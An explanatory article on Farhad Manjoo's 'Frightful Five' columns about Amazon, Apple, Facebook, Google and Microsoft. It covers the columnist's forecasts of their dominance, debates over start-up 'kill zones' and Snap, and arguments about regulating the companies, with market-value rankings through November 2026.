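# Farhad Manjoo's "Frightful Five" columns on the power of big tech companies

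## The January 2016 column: why five companies would stay on top

The "Frightful Five" are Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Google (owned by Alphabet) and Microsoft. The journalist Farhad Manjoo coined the name in January 2016 and used it in New York Times columns that ran into 2018. Manjoo argued that the companies had become too entrenched for start-ups to displace and that governments could not ignore their power.

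Manjoo, who uses the pronoun "they", wrote about technology for Salon, Slate and The Wall Street Journal before the Times hired them in January 2014 to write its technology column, "State of the Art". They became an opinion columnist in 2018 and left the paper in 2023. Before using the name "Frightful Five", they had written about the giants as a group in an October 2011 Fast Company article, "The Great Tech War of 2012", which covered Apple, Facebook, Google and Amazon as rivals. *Tech Giants The Moligopoly Hypothezis and Holitic Competition* (Petit, 2016) cites that article among press accounts of the companies' battles. In October 2017, National Public Radio's Fresh Air built an interview, *How 5 Tech Giants Have Become More Like Governments Than Companies* (2017), around the series.

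Manjoo introduced the name on January 20, 2016, in *Tech's 'Frightful 5' Will Dominate Digital Life for Foreseeable Future*, writing that they had chosen it "not just because I'm a Tarantino fan". Quentin Tarantino's film *The Hateful Eight* had opened a few weeks earlier. Other writers preferred GAFA, for Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, which leaves out Microsoft. Barwise and Watkins (2018) subtitled their chapter *The Evolution of Digital Dominance* "How and Why We Got to GAFA", though they counted Microsoft among the world's five most valuable public companies.

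### The argument

Manjoo argued that none of the five companies was losing when compared with the rest of the technology industry and the rest of the economy. This went against the industry's belief that one clever start-up could ruin any winner. Eric Schmidt, then Alphabet's executive chairman, liked to say that someone in a garage was gunning for the company. People in Silicon Valley also played a parlor game called "Who's Losing?", which Manjoo thought missed the point. A year earlier the answer had been Google, whose advertising business looked vulnerable to Facebook. In January 2016 it was Apple, because investors feared a slowdown in iPhone sales.

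Manjoo argued that the five companies would stay on top because they owned platforms, technologies that other businesses had to build on or use to reach customers. Microsoft had Windows on desktop computers, and Google had web search. Google and Apple controlled the operating systems of mobile phones and the apps that ran on them. Facebook and Google controlled internet advertising. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rented out the cloud services (computing power and storage supplied over the internet) that many start-ups ran on. Amazon was also building a shopping and shipping system that other retailers increasingly needed. Manjoo wrote that a customer might avoid one or two of these platforms, but hardly all of them.

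A successful newcomer therefore tends to enrich the incumbents. Netflix hosted its films on Amazon's cloud while competing with Amazon for viewers. Google's venture capital arm held a large stake in Uber. Apple and Google took a cut of payments inside apps, and start-ups bought advertisements from Google and Facebook to get people to download their apps.

Network effects then keep users from leaving. A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. Manjoo gave the example of messaging. People chat on Facebook Messenger or WhatsApp, which Facebook also owns, because everyone they want to reach is already there, and a rival would start without those users even if its software were better.

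Manjoo's last argument is that a company that already has the users, the data and the money can enter a new market late and still do well. Apple's music subscription service arrived after its competitors and signed up 10 million subscribers in six months. Facebook used its main app to push people toward Messenger. Apple could also use sales data from its app store to learn which features to add to the iPhone. Geoffrey Parker, a business professor at Tulane University whom Manjoo interviewed, described this as research and development that other companies pay for. Parker also thought the five had been lucky, because cheap computing, wider network connections and mobile phones all arrived together when the companies were ready to grow.

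Manjoo allowed that new giants could emerge, and named Uber, Airbnb and Netflix as candidates. But he predicted that any such company would join the five rather than replace them.

The examples support some of these steps better than others. The platform examples describe arrangements that existed in 2016 and show real dependence. The evidence on expansion is weaker because it includes only successes. The column does not consider cases like Amazon's Fire phone, which had recently failed despite the company's customers and cash.

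Manjoo conceded that giants can fade. People once thought IBM, Cisco, Intel and Oracle unbeatable, but by 2016 all four were much less influential, though still large. Manjoo also named two outside threats, Chinese companies with their own platforms and government regulation, but doubted that either would change the five companies' overall dominance. If Alibaba beat Amazon in India, Amazon would still have the rest of the world. When the US Justice Department accused Apple of conspiring to raise e-book prices, Amazon benefited. These examples better support the claim that the five would stay on top as a group than the claim that each of them would, since Apple lost in the e-book case.

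Within days, the Disruptive Competition Project, the blog of a technology trade association in Washington, published a reply. *In Technology Markets, the Safe Money is On Disruption* pointed out that a year earlier Manjoo had written a column titled "Google, Mighty Now, but Not Forever". Its main objection was that, because barriers to entry are low online, customers who can flock to a better product almost instantly can leave it just as fast. Unlike technology companies, drug companies have a record of lasting, because regulation and high capital costs shelter them, and eight of the ten largest trace their roots to the 19th century.

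The blog also compared Manjoo's forecast to a parlay, a bet that pays only if every pick wins. If each company had, say, an independent 80% chance of staying dominant, all five would do so only about a third of the time. The blog then predicted that in five years, the five would not all be dominant.

### Giving up the Five: the May 2017 quiz

Sixteen months after naming the group, Manjoo wrote about their own household rather than the industry. After buying a television, they noticed that the set, the accessories, the advice and the installer had all come through Amazon. In *Technology's frightful five*, Manjoo calculated that nearly 10% of their household's commercial transactions in 2016 had gone through Amazon, far more than through any other company. The figure counts transactions, so it doesn't directly measure the share of spending.

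The column came with a quiz in which an evil, technology-hating monarch forces readers to abandon all five companies, and they choose the order. Manjoo would give up Facebook first and Microsoft second, with some regret over Word. Apple would go third, which would mean losing an iPhone and two computers. Google was fourth, because Manjoo could not imagine doing their job without its search engine. Amazon was last. Manjoo had first tried it as a curious student, when it was a bookshop, and it had since become the family's supplier of diapers, paper towels and television.

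In early results that Thrive Global reported, 56% of readers who responded also dropped Facebook first, and 1% kept it until last. More readers kept Alphabet until last (39%) than any other company, followed by Apple (34%).

These numbers describe people who chose to take a quiz attached to a newspaper column, and they were collected while the quiz was still running. These readers may well own more iPhones than the public does, and their answers cannot be used to estimate the views of Americans in general. The quiz did not ask for reasons, and it forced a ranking, so even a person who would have hated to lose any of the companies had to choose one to give up first. The results show only that, within this group, attachment to the five was very uneven, and that the gap between Facebook and Alphabet was too wide to be explained by a few unusual answers.

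That unevenness complicates the 2016 argument, in which Facebook's messaging apps were the main example of a network effect. Manjoo could leave Facebook easily because their friends and colleagues were on Twitter, Slack and Apple's messaging service. Network effects tie people to the services their contacts use, and in 2017 those were often services other than Facebook. It is also much easier to stop buying from a company than to escape its platforms. Someone who closed an Amazon account and then watched Netflix would still have been using Amazon's servers.

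### Benedict Evans's objection

Benedict Evans, an analyst at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the most careful case for doubt in October 2017, though much of it agrees with Manjoo. In *The scale of tech winners*, Evans (2017) calculated that the four GAFA companies together had more than three times the revenue of Microsoft and Intel combined, and about ten times the revenue those two had when they were dominant. At that scale, the four could try watches, chips and cars as side projects without risking the whole business.

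Evans also thought their managers had learned from what happened to Yahoo, AOL and MySpace, and acted early. He suggested that disruption may stop working once everyone has read the book about it. When mobile phones threatened to break Facebook's service into separate apps, for example, its founder spent more than 10% of the company to buy the most successful of those apps.

Even so, Evans expected the giants to fade, because large, dominant companies "don't last". Either they lose their market or the market stops mattering. Nokia had nearly half of the mobile handset market and lost all of it. IBM kept the mainframe market, but people stopped caring about mainframes. Microsoft gave up on Windows Mobile after 20 years of work on mobile devices. Its failure is directly relevant to Manjoo's claim about expansion, because Microsoft had plenty of users, data and money from PCs and still could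 not use them to succeed in phones.

Evans did not name Manjoo, but a Ricochet post from the same autumn, *Will Apple, Google, Facebook, and Amazon Be Forever Dominant?*, presented the two views together. Evans conceded that a forecast of change is unfalsifiable if it doesn't specify what will change, and that a forecast of no change is unfalsifiable too. Manjoo's forecast is somewhat easier to test, because Manjoo names the companies and predicts what will happen when a new giant appears. But Manjoo gives no date, and "foreseeable future" could mean a long time.

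The two writers also disagree about what counts as staying on top. Manjoo saw Microsoft in 2016 as a giant on the rebound, while Evans saw it as a company that, like IBM, had to compete in a market that others shaped. Evans (2020) later wrote in *How to lose a monopoly* that "being rich is not the same as being powerful." Microsoft was much bigger in 2020 than in 1995, but so was IBM, and nobody would take IBM's share price as proof that it dominated technology.

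### The ranks in 2016 and in 2026

Market value, the price of all a company's shares, is therefore a test of wealth and only indirectly of power. It is still a fair test because Manjoo used it, closing the 2016 column by noting that all five companies were among the ten most valuable in the United States. The table compares those ranks with the ranks on November 19, 2026. *После IPO Anthropic занял седьмое место среди самых дорогих компаний мира* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, took the later ranks from Bloomberg. That list covers the whole world, but its first seven companies are all American, so the two sets of ranks are comparable.

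| Company | US rank, January 2016 | Rank, November 2026 | Value, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 1 | $5.1 trillion |
| Alphabet (Google) | 2 | 4 | $3.3 trillion |
| Microsoft | 3 | 2 | $3.7 trillion |
| Facebook (Meta) | 7 | below 7 | not in the first seven |
| Amazon | 9 | 5 | $2.8 trillion |
| Nvidia | outside the top ten | 3 | $3.5 trillion |
| SpaceX | privately held | 6 | $1.9 trillion |
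| Anthropic | did not exist | 7 | $1.8 trillion |

Manjoo's prediction did better in the intervening years than the end point suggests. About six months after the column, Amazon and Facebook passed Exxon Mobil, and the five became the most valuable companies in the country, as Fortune reported in *The five most valuable companies in America all have this in common* (2016). They still held the top five places at the end of 2020, just before the Disruptive Competition Project's deadline, so by this measure its counter-forecast failed. Meta fell out of the world's top ten in 2022 but recovered, and at the end of 2025 the five ranked second to sixth in the world, behind Nvidia.

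The Chinese threat was also smaller than it might have been, at least in market value. Alibaba and Tencent were both among the world's ten most valuable companies at the end of 2017, but they had dropped out of the top ten by September 2026.

The rankings near the top have changed quickly of late, so exact positions deserve little weight. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI systems run on, was first until October 30, when Apple passed it. The Straits Times, in *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company* (2026), attributed the change to worries about AI spending, which Apple had largely avoided. Two weeks later, Thoelcke (2026), in *Nvidia Lost the World's Most Valuable Company Title*, reported that Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% since early October. Thoelcke also discussed Cisco, one of the faded giants on Manjoo's list. Cisco's shares have nearly tripled since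 January 2000, but it never led the market again.

Anthropic's place is the least certain. The developer of the Claude AI models first sold shares to the public on November 19, and outlets disagreed about its value at the close of trading that day. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026) gave $1.8 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gave about $1.75 trillion. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gave a far lower figure in its headline. At $1.3 trillion, Anthropic might not be seventh, and Meta could rank one place higher.

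Meta has slipped only relative to other companies. At the end of September 2026 it was worth about $1.8 trillion, roughly seven times Facebook's value in the spring of 2016. Manjoo's forecast that new giants would join the five without replacing them has held for four of the companies and is arguable for the fifth. Manjoo was less accurate about which companies would join, since Uber, Airbnb and Netflix are all missing from the top seven. Nvidia's rise also fits the 2016 argument, though in a way Manjoo did not anticipate. It grew by selling chips to the five, among others, and so came to own a platform they depend on.

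## The October 2017 column: how start-ups enrich the companies they challenge

Unlike Nvidia, which sells to the five companies, most young technology companies have to buy from them. In *How the Frightful Five Put Start-Ups in a Lose-Lose Situation* (October 18, 2017), Manjoo argued that the Five therefore make money from a start-up even when it has the better idea.

Silicon Valley still believed that its giants would fall as IBM had, but Manjoo wrote, "Well, maybe not this time." In Manjoo's view, momentum had shifted almost completely to the big companies, which were on their way to owning artificial intelligence, voice assistants, robotics and home automation. Shah's *Level Playing Field?*, a response published the next day on the technology news site Xconomy, quoted Manjoo's description of the start-up economy as a "heads-I-win-tails-you-lose proposition" for the Five.

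### Buying, copying, suing and charging

Manjoo named four ways a giant can benefit from a start-up. It can buy the start-up, which removes a possible rival and brings in its users. ProMarket, the blog of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, counted more than 436 purchases by the five companies in the decade to 2018. If the founders won't sell, the giant can copy the product and add it to an app that people already have on their phones.

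A giant can also go to court, where it can hold out longer than a small company. The evidence on lawsuits is thin, and some of it concerns cases brought by the smaller company. At a Stigler Center conference in 2018, the patent specialist Elvir Causevic argued that changes to US patent law since 2011 had left small companies with little protection, so that a giant might find it cheaper to infringe a patent than to pay royalties. Causevic's example was Immersion, which sued Apple in 2016 over touch-feedback technology and settled for what Causevic called peanuts. But Immersion was a 20-year-old company with about a thousand patents, so its case is weak evidence about start-ups.

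Finally, the giant can charge the start-up for using its cloud services, app stores and advertising, the platforms Manjoo had described in 2016. Manjoo told Fresh Air that Apple and Google took 30% of app sales. The giant buys, copies or sues a start-up in response to a threat, but it collects fees whether or not it has noticed the start-up. Fees are therefore the best support for Manjoo's claim that the Five win either way. They vary a lot with the business, though. An app funded by advertising has few sales for the stores to take 30% of, but it may need many servers.

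### Snap's offer, its imitators and its cloud bill

Manjoo's main example was Snap, the maker of Snapchat. People use Snapchat to send pictures that disappear after viewing and to post "stories", slideshows of their day that friends can watch for 24 hours.

Facebook tried several times to buy Snap and offered $3 billion in 2013, but Snap refused. According to ProMarket, Snap also turned down $30 billion from Google in 2016. Facebook then copied Stories into its own apps. Instagram introduced its version in August 2016, and it soon had far more users than the original. Facebook's main app followed in March 2017, the same month Snap sold shares to the public. Manjoo said on the radio that the copying happened right after that offering, but investors who bought shares in it already knew about Instagram's version, the most damaging copy.

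Manjoo told Fresh Air that half of Snapchat's revenue went to Google for hosting its content. Snap's filings can be used to check this claim. Business Insider's *Snap will pay Google at least $400 million a year* quoted the contract terms from Snap's share-offering documents. Snap had to buy at least $400 million of cloud services in each of five years, though in each of the first four it could defer up to 15% of that amount to a later year. Fortune (2017) reported that Snap had also committed to spend $1 billion with Amazon over five years, starting with $50 million in 2017 and $125 million in 2018. The revenue figures come from Snap's *Form 8-K* (2018) and its results for 2018.

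| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Snap's revenue | $824.9 million | about $1.2 billion |
| Minimum purchases from Google | $400 million | $400 million |
| Google minimum as a share of revenue | 48% | about a third |
| Minimum purchases from Amazon | $50 million | $125 million |
| Both minimums as a share of revenue | 55% | about 44% |

Manjoo was close for 2017, when Snap's minimum commitment to Google was $400 million, or 48% of its $824.9 million in revenue. If Snap postponed as much as the contract allowed, the minimum was $340 million, or 41%. Its actual payments to Google could have been higher. The share was so large partly because Snap had only begun to earn revenue. Revenue grew by 43% in 2018 while the Google minimum stayed the same, so the share fell quickly.

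The contracts also show that Snap had some bargaining power. Data Center Knowledge's *Snap Signed Five-Year, $2B Deal to Use Google's Cloud* reported that Snap got discounted prices from Google in return for its commitment. Snap could also make Google and Amazon compete for its business. But both suppliers belonged to the Five, and Snap warned investors that any disruption of its use of Google's cloud would seriously harm the business.

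Snap is harder to see as being in a "lose-lose situation". Its public offering alone brought in nearly $2.7 billion, almost as much as Facebook had offered for the whole company. The founders did well by refusing to sell, even though Facebook copied Snap and Google charged it large sums.

### The limits Manjoo granted

Manjoo reported that many investors and start-up executives disagreed. They argued that the Five had not won completely, given the "insane amounts of money pouring into startups". Manjoo also pointed to IAC, a holding company whose brands included Tinder and Vimeo, as proof that a technology business could thrive outside the Five. IAC is an exception to the claims about buying and copying, but less of one to the claim about fees, since Tinder reaches most of its customers through Apple's and Google's app stores.

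The same autumn, Manjoo's column *The Frightful Five Want to Rule Entertainment. They Are Hitting Limits* argued that money and users had not been enough for the giants to take over film, television and music. This gave an example that the January 2016 column lacked, of a market the giants had entered without winning. Netflix is both a customer and a rival of Amazon, which shows that a company can pay one of the Five and still beat it.

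### Project DISCO's reply

The most direct reply to the start-up column was *Manjoo*, a post on Project DISCO, the blog that had bet against Manjoo's forecast in 2016. The blog is run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members then included Amazon, Facebook and Google. The association therefore had an interest in the answer, which is a reason to check its claims but not to dismiss them.

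Project DISCO found it strange to criticize companies for being nimble and worried about competition. When Instagram copied Stories, its users got a feature they liked without moving to Snapchat. Owners of Amazon's Echo speaker also benefit when Apple and Google release their own speakers, because Amazon has to improve the Echo to keep them. This is a good argument about users in 2017, but it doesn't address Manjoo's worry about what happens next if inventors expect a giant to copy whatever works.

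The blog also denied that anyone had battered Snap, saying the company was winning users, "a fact reflected in its stock". Snap's daily users did rise by 18% in 2017, but its stock was poor evidence, because that autumn the shares were trading below the price at which the company had sold them in March.

Project DISCO quoted Snap's own filing to argue that renting cloud services from Google gave Snap a "capital-light business model" and spared it the cost of building data centers. Snap's later accounts support this, since it spent only $84.5 million on buildings and equipment in 2017, less than 50 cents for each daily user. A start-up that had to build its own data centers first might never have reached 187 million people. The blog was right that renting helped Snap, but this doesn't contradict Manjoo's point that Google gets paid whether Snap succeeds or fails. Manjoo did invite the objection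 by describing Google as "feeding off Snap's carcass," since Google had good reason to want such a large customer to survive.

Project DISCO's last argument was that founders and their investors often want to sell. YouTube, Instagram and WhatsApp had exciting technology but no sustainable revenue when larger companies bought them. In a later analysis of bills that would have restricted such purchases, CCIA judged that 82% of 7,247 acquired start-ups were too small or too unprofitable to go public. The five companies accounted for only 3% of the purchases but 13% of the money spent.

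A sale was probably the best result available to most of these founders, but Manjoo's claim was also about later start-ups. The hope of selling to Google might encourage people to start companies, or the fear of competing with it might put them off. Only evidence on what investors and founders do can show which effect is larger.

### Do purchases by the giants scare off investors?

Investors use the term "kill zone" for a market they avoid because a tech giant may buy or copy anyone who enters it. "The Kill Zone is a real thing," the venture capitalist Albert Wenger said at the 2018 Stigler Center conference, and he quoted an investor who backed only companies outside the zones of Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Google. Wenger added that Microsoft had one in the late 1990s.

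In *Kill Zone*, Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020) used network effects and the trouble of switching to explain why the prospect of a rich buyer might discourage investors. People who try a new social app have to learn it and persuade their friends to join. If they expect Facebook to buy the app soon, they can wait for its features to appear in Facebook instead. The app then attracts fewer early users and is worth less, even to a buyer, so investors hesitate to fund it. The economists found that venture capital for start-ups similar to the acquired ones fell after major acquisitions by Facebook and Google, but they had only a handful of deals to study.

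Koski, Kässi and Braesemann used far more data in *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups* (2026). They took 742 product markets from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and recorded when one of the Five or IBM first bought a company in each. They then matched these with markets in similar industries that were growing at similar rates, but where none of the six had bought anything. In the five years after the first purchase, the rate at which new companies entered fell by more than 20% relative to the matched markets in both the United States and the European Union, and venture funding fell by 56% in the EU. In the United States, venture funding was significantly lower than in the matched markets from the fifth year on.

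The American funding result is less secure than it looks. Before the purchases, the markets that the giants chose attracted much more money than the matched ones, but that advantage seems to have been shrinking already. On a logarithmic scale, it fell from 2.05 three years before the purchase to 1.44 two years before. Both estimates are imprecise, but part of the fall after the purchases may reflect fading interest in a fashionable market. The result for new companies in the United States shows no such early decline.

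Koski and colleagues also allow for a different explanation, that investors may have backed several similar start-ups in the hope that a giant would buy one, and lost interest once it had bought one. Braesemann (2026), in *When big tech plays like Man United*, described start-ups as an industry that learns to produce companies for the giants to buy. On this account, the giants attract investment before a purchase and drive it away afterwards.

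Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025), in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*, found the opposite. They studied American start-ups that companies of any kind had bought between 2014 and 2016, and used the wording of business descriptions to find other start-ups doing similar work. They compared funding in the lines of business of 750 acquired start-ups with funding in those of similar start-ups that had stayed independent. After a purchase, venture investment in start-ups doing similar work roughly tripled, and the chance that a new company would raise money in a given year rose by about seven percentage points. They argue that investors take a purchase as a sign that a market is worth entering.

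This is good evidence about acquisitions in general but weak evidence about the Five, which made only 27 of the 750 purchases. Jin and colleagues found no significant difference between those deals and the rest, but the margin of error is so wide that funding after a purchase by one of the Five could have been over 90% lower than after other purchases, or about ten times as high. Jin had worked at Amazon for a year, and Jin and Wagman had consulted for some of the companies in the study, as the paper discloses.

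Timing may explain much of the disagreement. In *Start-up Acquisitions, Venture Capital and Innovation*, Gugler, Szücs and Wohak (2023) examined several hundred purchases by Manjoo's five companies. They found "a clear negative impact on investment" that eased over time, perhaps because the five were competing more with one another. According to a summary by WU Vienna, their university, the harm was clearest until about 2010. The headline figures from Koski and colleagues also reflect the earlier period, since they exclude markets that a giant first entered after 2011, while Jin and colleagues studied deals from 2014 onward. The best evidence for a kill zone therefore comes from well before Manjoo wrote about one.

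In its *Analysis of the Performance of European Venture Capital Funded Startups* (2026), the trade association CCIA rejects the idea of a kill zone in Europe because venture funding there generally grew until 2021. But investors may respond to a kill zone by moving money to safer markets without reducing their total funding, so the total can't settle the question. In the data that Koski and colleagues used, worldwide venture funding rose by more than 25% a year on average, even as the markets where giants had bought companies fell behind the others.

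These studies measure only what happens after a giant buys a start-up. They leave Manjoo's main example largely untested, because Facebook copied Snap rather than buying it.

### How Snap fared

Snap's revenue doubled in 2017, but the company lost $3.4 billion, including $2.6 billion in stock awards to employees. In 2018 revenue kept growing while daily users stalled at 186 million, one million fewer than a year before. That fits Manjoo's remark to Fresh Air that the Five set a ceiling on how successful a new idea can be, though the ceiling later rose. At the end of 2024 Snap was still independent and had about 450 million daily users. It took in about $5.4 billion that year and still lost about $700 million.

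## The columns on government: can the five companies be regulated?

In January 2016, Manjoo doubted that governments could check the Five if start-ups could not, but kept returning to the question. Over the next two years, Manjoo went from expecting a worldwide fight over the companies' power to predicting that Washington, at least, would not stop them.

### From foreign resistance to "we won't"

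In *Why the World Is Drawing Battle Lines Against American Tech Giants* (June 1, 2016), Manjoo wrote that one comfort for Americans was that the Five were American companies, which tended to favor free trade, free expression and light regulation. In other countries, people had reason to fear the companies' being American, because they left less room for local competitors and more room for spying by the US government.

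European governments had resisted the most, with privacy rules and antitrust investigations. The European Commission was also considering whether to make streaming services such as Netflix carry local programs and help pay for them. Manjoo called all this a taste of "a coming global freak-out" and saw similar disputes in China, India and Brazil.

That forecast has held up well. A year later the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favoring its own services in search results, a case that the Benton Institute's *Is Amazon getting too big?* linked to wider concern about market power. In January 2026, ITIF's *Big Tech Is Not the "Main Enemy"* listed Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Indonesia, South Africa, South Korea and the United Kingdom among the countries trying to constrain American technology companies. ITIF, a Washington think tank that takes donations from such companies, objects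 to these efforts and has a reason to make them sound hostile. Still, its list includes several close American allies, so the resistance is not confined to rivals of the United States.

Manjoo applied the argument to the United States in *Tech Giants Seem Invincible. That Worries Lawmakers* (January 4, 2017). Start-ups no longer looked like much of a threat to the Five, so Manjoo expected the next era in technology to set five companies "that can only get bigger" against governments that saw them as a danger to government authority. Julius Genachowski, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told Manjoo that American policy had generally helped young companies against established ones. Under President Obama, the commission barred telephone and cable companies from favoring some online content over other content, a rule that technology companies liked. But the Five had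 since become established companies, and could expect governments to weigh their harms as well as their benefits.

Manjoo also thought the public had begun to sour on the Five. Manjoo's main evidence was Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI get into a terrorist's iPhone, when a majority of Americans thought Apple should give in. This is weak evidence, because people can side with the police in a terrorism case and still like the company. Polls from later in 2017 suggest otherwise. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, collected some of them in The Week's *Uncle Sam is not going to smash Silicon Valley*. Google had a net favorability of 82%, Amazon 77% and Facebook 60%, and a separate index of brand reputation had barely moved in a year of bad headlines.

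By October 25, 2017, Manjoo had come to think that this affection protected the companies. In *Can Washington Stop Big Tech Companies? Don't Bet on It*, they recalled that Americans had turned to their government against the railroads, the oil and steel trusts, the telephone monopoly and the tobacco companies. But the Five had enjoyed a "special pass" for nearly two decades, under presidents of both parties. "We can stop them," Manjoo wrote. "But in all likelihood, we won't."

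The Five were difficult to regulate partly because people had willingly let them into their lives and then found them hard to do without. Also, only a couple of them had a monopoly or shared a market with a single rival, as Google and Facebook did in digital advertising.

Pethokoukis reached the same forecast by comparing the companies with the big banks. Americans hated Wall Street after the 2008 financial crisis, yet Congress passed a reform law that left the largest banks intact, and they kept growing. Pethokoukis found it "almost fantastical" that Washington would be harder on companies people liked. He expected some milder regulation to succeed, and was open to a special court with the engineering and economic expertise to hear complaints against the platforms. But the comparison is incomplete, because breaking up the banks would probably have taken a new law, whereas the government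 can bring an antitrust suit under laws more than a century old, without waiting for public anger or for Congress.

### Amazon and the consumer welfare standard

Whether the government could use those old laws against the Five depended on how courts read them. Since the 1980s, American courts and agencies have mostly followed the consumer welfare standard, which judges a company's conduct by the harm it does to consumers, mainly through higher prices. Manjoo told Fresh Air that the government had previously been stricter about corporate size and more willing to block mergers. The change came from the Reagan administration and a group of economists and lawyers known as the Chicago School.

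Amazon was Manjoo's example of a company that this approach could not handle. Every retailer feared it, and people who understood online shopping thought it would dominate the business. But Manjoo put its share at less than half of online sales and "something like 8 percent" of all retail sales in the United States. It was about a quarter the size of Walmart and had only just overtaken Costco.

The 8% figure is probably too high. Online sales made up about 9% of American retail in 2017, so a company with less than half of them would have had under 5% of the total, plus a little for its physical stores. A lower figure strengthens Manjoo's point, since Amazon looks even less like a monopoly by the usual measure. Fortune (2019) reported that about 47% of online sales went through Amazon in 2019, and that such shares alone would not alarm American regulators. Standard Oil had as much as 88% of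 its market in the late 19th century.

Regulators could not rely on prices either. Amazon's investors were betting on growth and did not expect much profit, so the company could keep cutting prices and force its competitors to follow. Judged on price alone, Amazon looked good for the public. A regulator who also considered the effects on suppliers and neighboring industries might notice that Amazon was building warehouses, robots and a delivery network that could let it dominate later.

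Lina Khan had made this case at length earlier in 2017, in a Yale Law Journal article called "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox". Defenders of the standard argue that the alternatives give officials too much say over how markets should look. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers* (2022), for example, describes the campaign against big technology companies as partly a reaction to their size, mixed with complaints about privacy and content that have little to do with competition. Project DISCO, the trade association's blog, argued that harm is hard to prove because companies that offer new services at lower prices are not causing any.

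Amazon's customers include the merchants who sell on its site, and Google's paying customers are advertisers, but both sides tended to talk as if only shoppers and users of free apps counted as consumers. A company can give one group a bargain while overcharging the other. The standard can account for that and for lost quality and innovation, although these are harder to measure than a price.

### Companies that resemble governments

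Manjoo's other explanation for Washington's inaction was that the Five had a kind of power that competition law was not designed for. On Fresh Air, Manjoo compared the companies to governments. The Defense Department and other public bodies once paid for the early research behind much of today's technology. Now the Five were doing much of that research, especially in artificial intelligence, and were building transport and delivery systems that Americans used to expect from the state. In the October 25 column, Manjoo added that people were calling on the companies to police speech, terrorism and sex trafficking, and to defend countries against digital attack.

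Jane Winn, a law professor at the University of Washington whom Manjoo interviewed for the June 2016 column, gave the most concrete version of the comparison. Amazon sets one set of rules for merchants in many countries, and as it grows, those rules can matter more to a merchant than national law. Winn thought Amazon might become the most powerful consumer protection agency in the world, though some governments would have no control over it. Because Amazon cares most about customer service, its rules might neglect things a country values more, such as workers' rights.

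Boyd (2016), in *One World is becoming a reality, but not a utopia*, took the interview as a sign that nation-states were becoming obsolete. Winn's example doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Amazon's harshest penalty is to ban a merchant from its site, which can ruin a business but is not a fine or a prison sentence. Amazon also has to obey the courts of any country where it trades. Its rules are like law mainly for merchants who have nowhere else to sell.

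The comparison is more useful for explaining why Manjoo found reform so difficult. After the 2016 election, many people wanted Facebook to remove false news. Facebook could hire fact-checkers, but it would then be deciding what was true for its users in every country, "something like the ministry of information", as Manjoo told Fresh Air. The company would gain this power by solving a problem it had caused. Manjoo made the same argument about several of the companies in *New York Times tech columnist Farhad Manjoo explains the 'Frightful Five'*, an April 2018 interview on Recode Decode. The argument applies best to speech, because a rule that stops Facebook from collecting some kinds of data, or a court order to sell Instagram, would reduce the company's power.

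### The case for a few large companies

In November 2017 Manjoo devoted a column to the other side of the argument, "The Upside of Being Ruled by the Five Tech Giants". Ricochet's *What's the Upside of America Being Home to the Tech Giants?* quoted it at length. One of Manjoo's sources, ITIF president Rob Atkinson, argued that large companies are easier to hold responsible because the public and Congress have only one or two firms to press when something goes wrong. Lawmakers could summon Facebook, Google and Twitter to explain Russian interference in the election, which would have been impossible with hundreds of small networks.

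Michael Lind, who had written a book with Atkinson in praise of big companies, argued that none of the Five sees itself as part of a group. He said each fears the other four as well as start-ups, so it keeps spending its profits on research and new products. Manjoo agreed that none of them had slowed down, and added that American owners at least felt bound by American laws and values.

The Ricochet post, though friendly to the companies, found Atkinson's argument weak and closer to cronyism, since fewer firms can also strike deals with the government more easily. Atkinson's argument also depends on a government willing to apply pressure, which Manjoo had just predicted the United States would lack. Lind's argument is stronger, and the spending he described was real. But his argument concerns how much the Five invent and has little bearing on whether they treat merchants, advertisers or smaller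 competitors fairly.

The blog Project DISCO objected to the premise that the companies had escaped regulation. It correctly noted that they were already subject to laws on privacy, consumer protection, unfair competition and intellectual property in the United States and Europe. But Manjoo had written only that most of the Five had been spared "much" legislation and scrutiny. Most of the laws the blog listed apply to businesses of every size, and in 2017 neither the United States nor the EU had a competition law written for the largest platforms.

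### What Manjoo wanted done

For some time, Manjoo was clearer about the harm than about the remedy. In *Tackling the Internet's Central Villain* (2018), they blamed the advertising business for much of what had gone wrong online, from Russian propaganda to disturbing children's videos, and called it "under-regulated and under-policed". In April 2019 they opened a Times series on privacy with *It's Time to Panic About Privacy*, which warned that companies were building a surveillance state in the West without "any real regulation". Both pieces treat the lack of rules as a cause of these problems.

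A month later Manjoo backed a specific measure, calling for cities, states and the federal government to impose an immediate moratorium on facial recognition. San Francisco had just voted to stop its police and other city agencies from using the technology. The column, which The Durango Herald reprinted as *Stop facial recognition*, relied on research by Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law. In one case, New York police had a blurred picture of a man stealing beer and thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they ran a photograph of Harrelson through their facial recognition system and arrested a man who matched it. Manjoo wanted a halt until people understood the risks, not a permanent ban. The proposal was aimed mainly at the police, so it would have restrained governments more than the Five.

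Manjoo's most detailed views on regulating one of the Five date from autumn 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked thousands of pages of internal documents. Many lawmakers wanted to change Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Manjoo opposed this in *Facebook is bad. Fixing it rashly could make it much worse* (2021). One bill would have removed the shield from sites that spread health misinformation in an emergency and let the secretary of health decide what counted as misinformation. Manjoo pointed out that a year earlier, that secretary would have been an appointee of President Trump, who had promoted ultraviolet light as a cure for Covid-19.

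Manjoo also feared that the change might strengthen Facebook, because only giants could afford to operate under constant threat of lawsuits. It raised the "ministry of information" problem again, except that now a government official would decide what was true and Facebook would enforce it. Manjoo preferred that Congress first create a commission with the power to make the companies disclose how their platforms work, before writing any new rules on speech.

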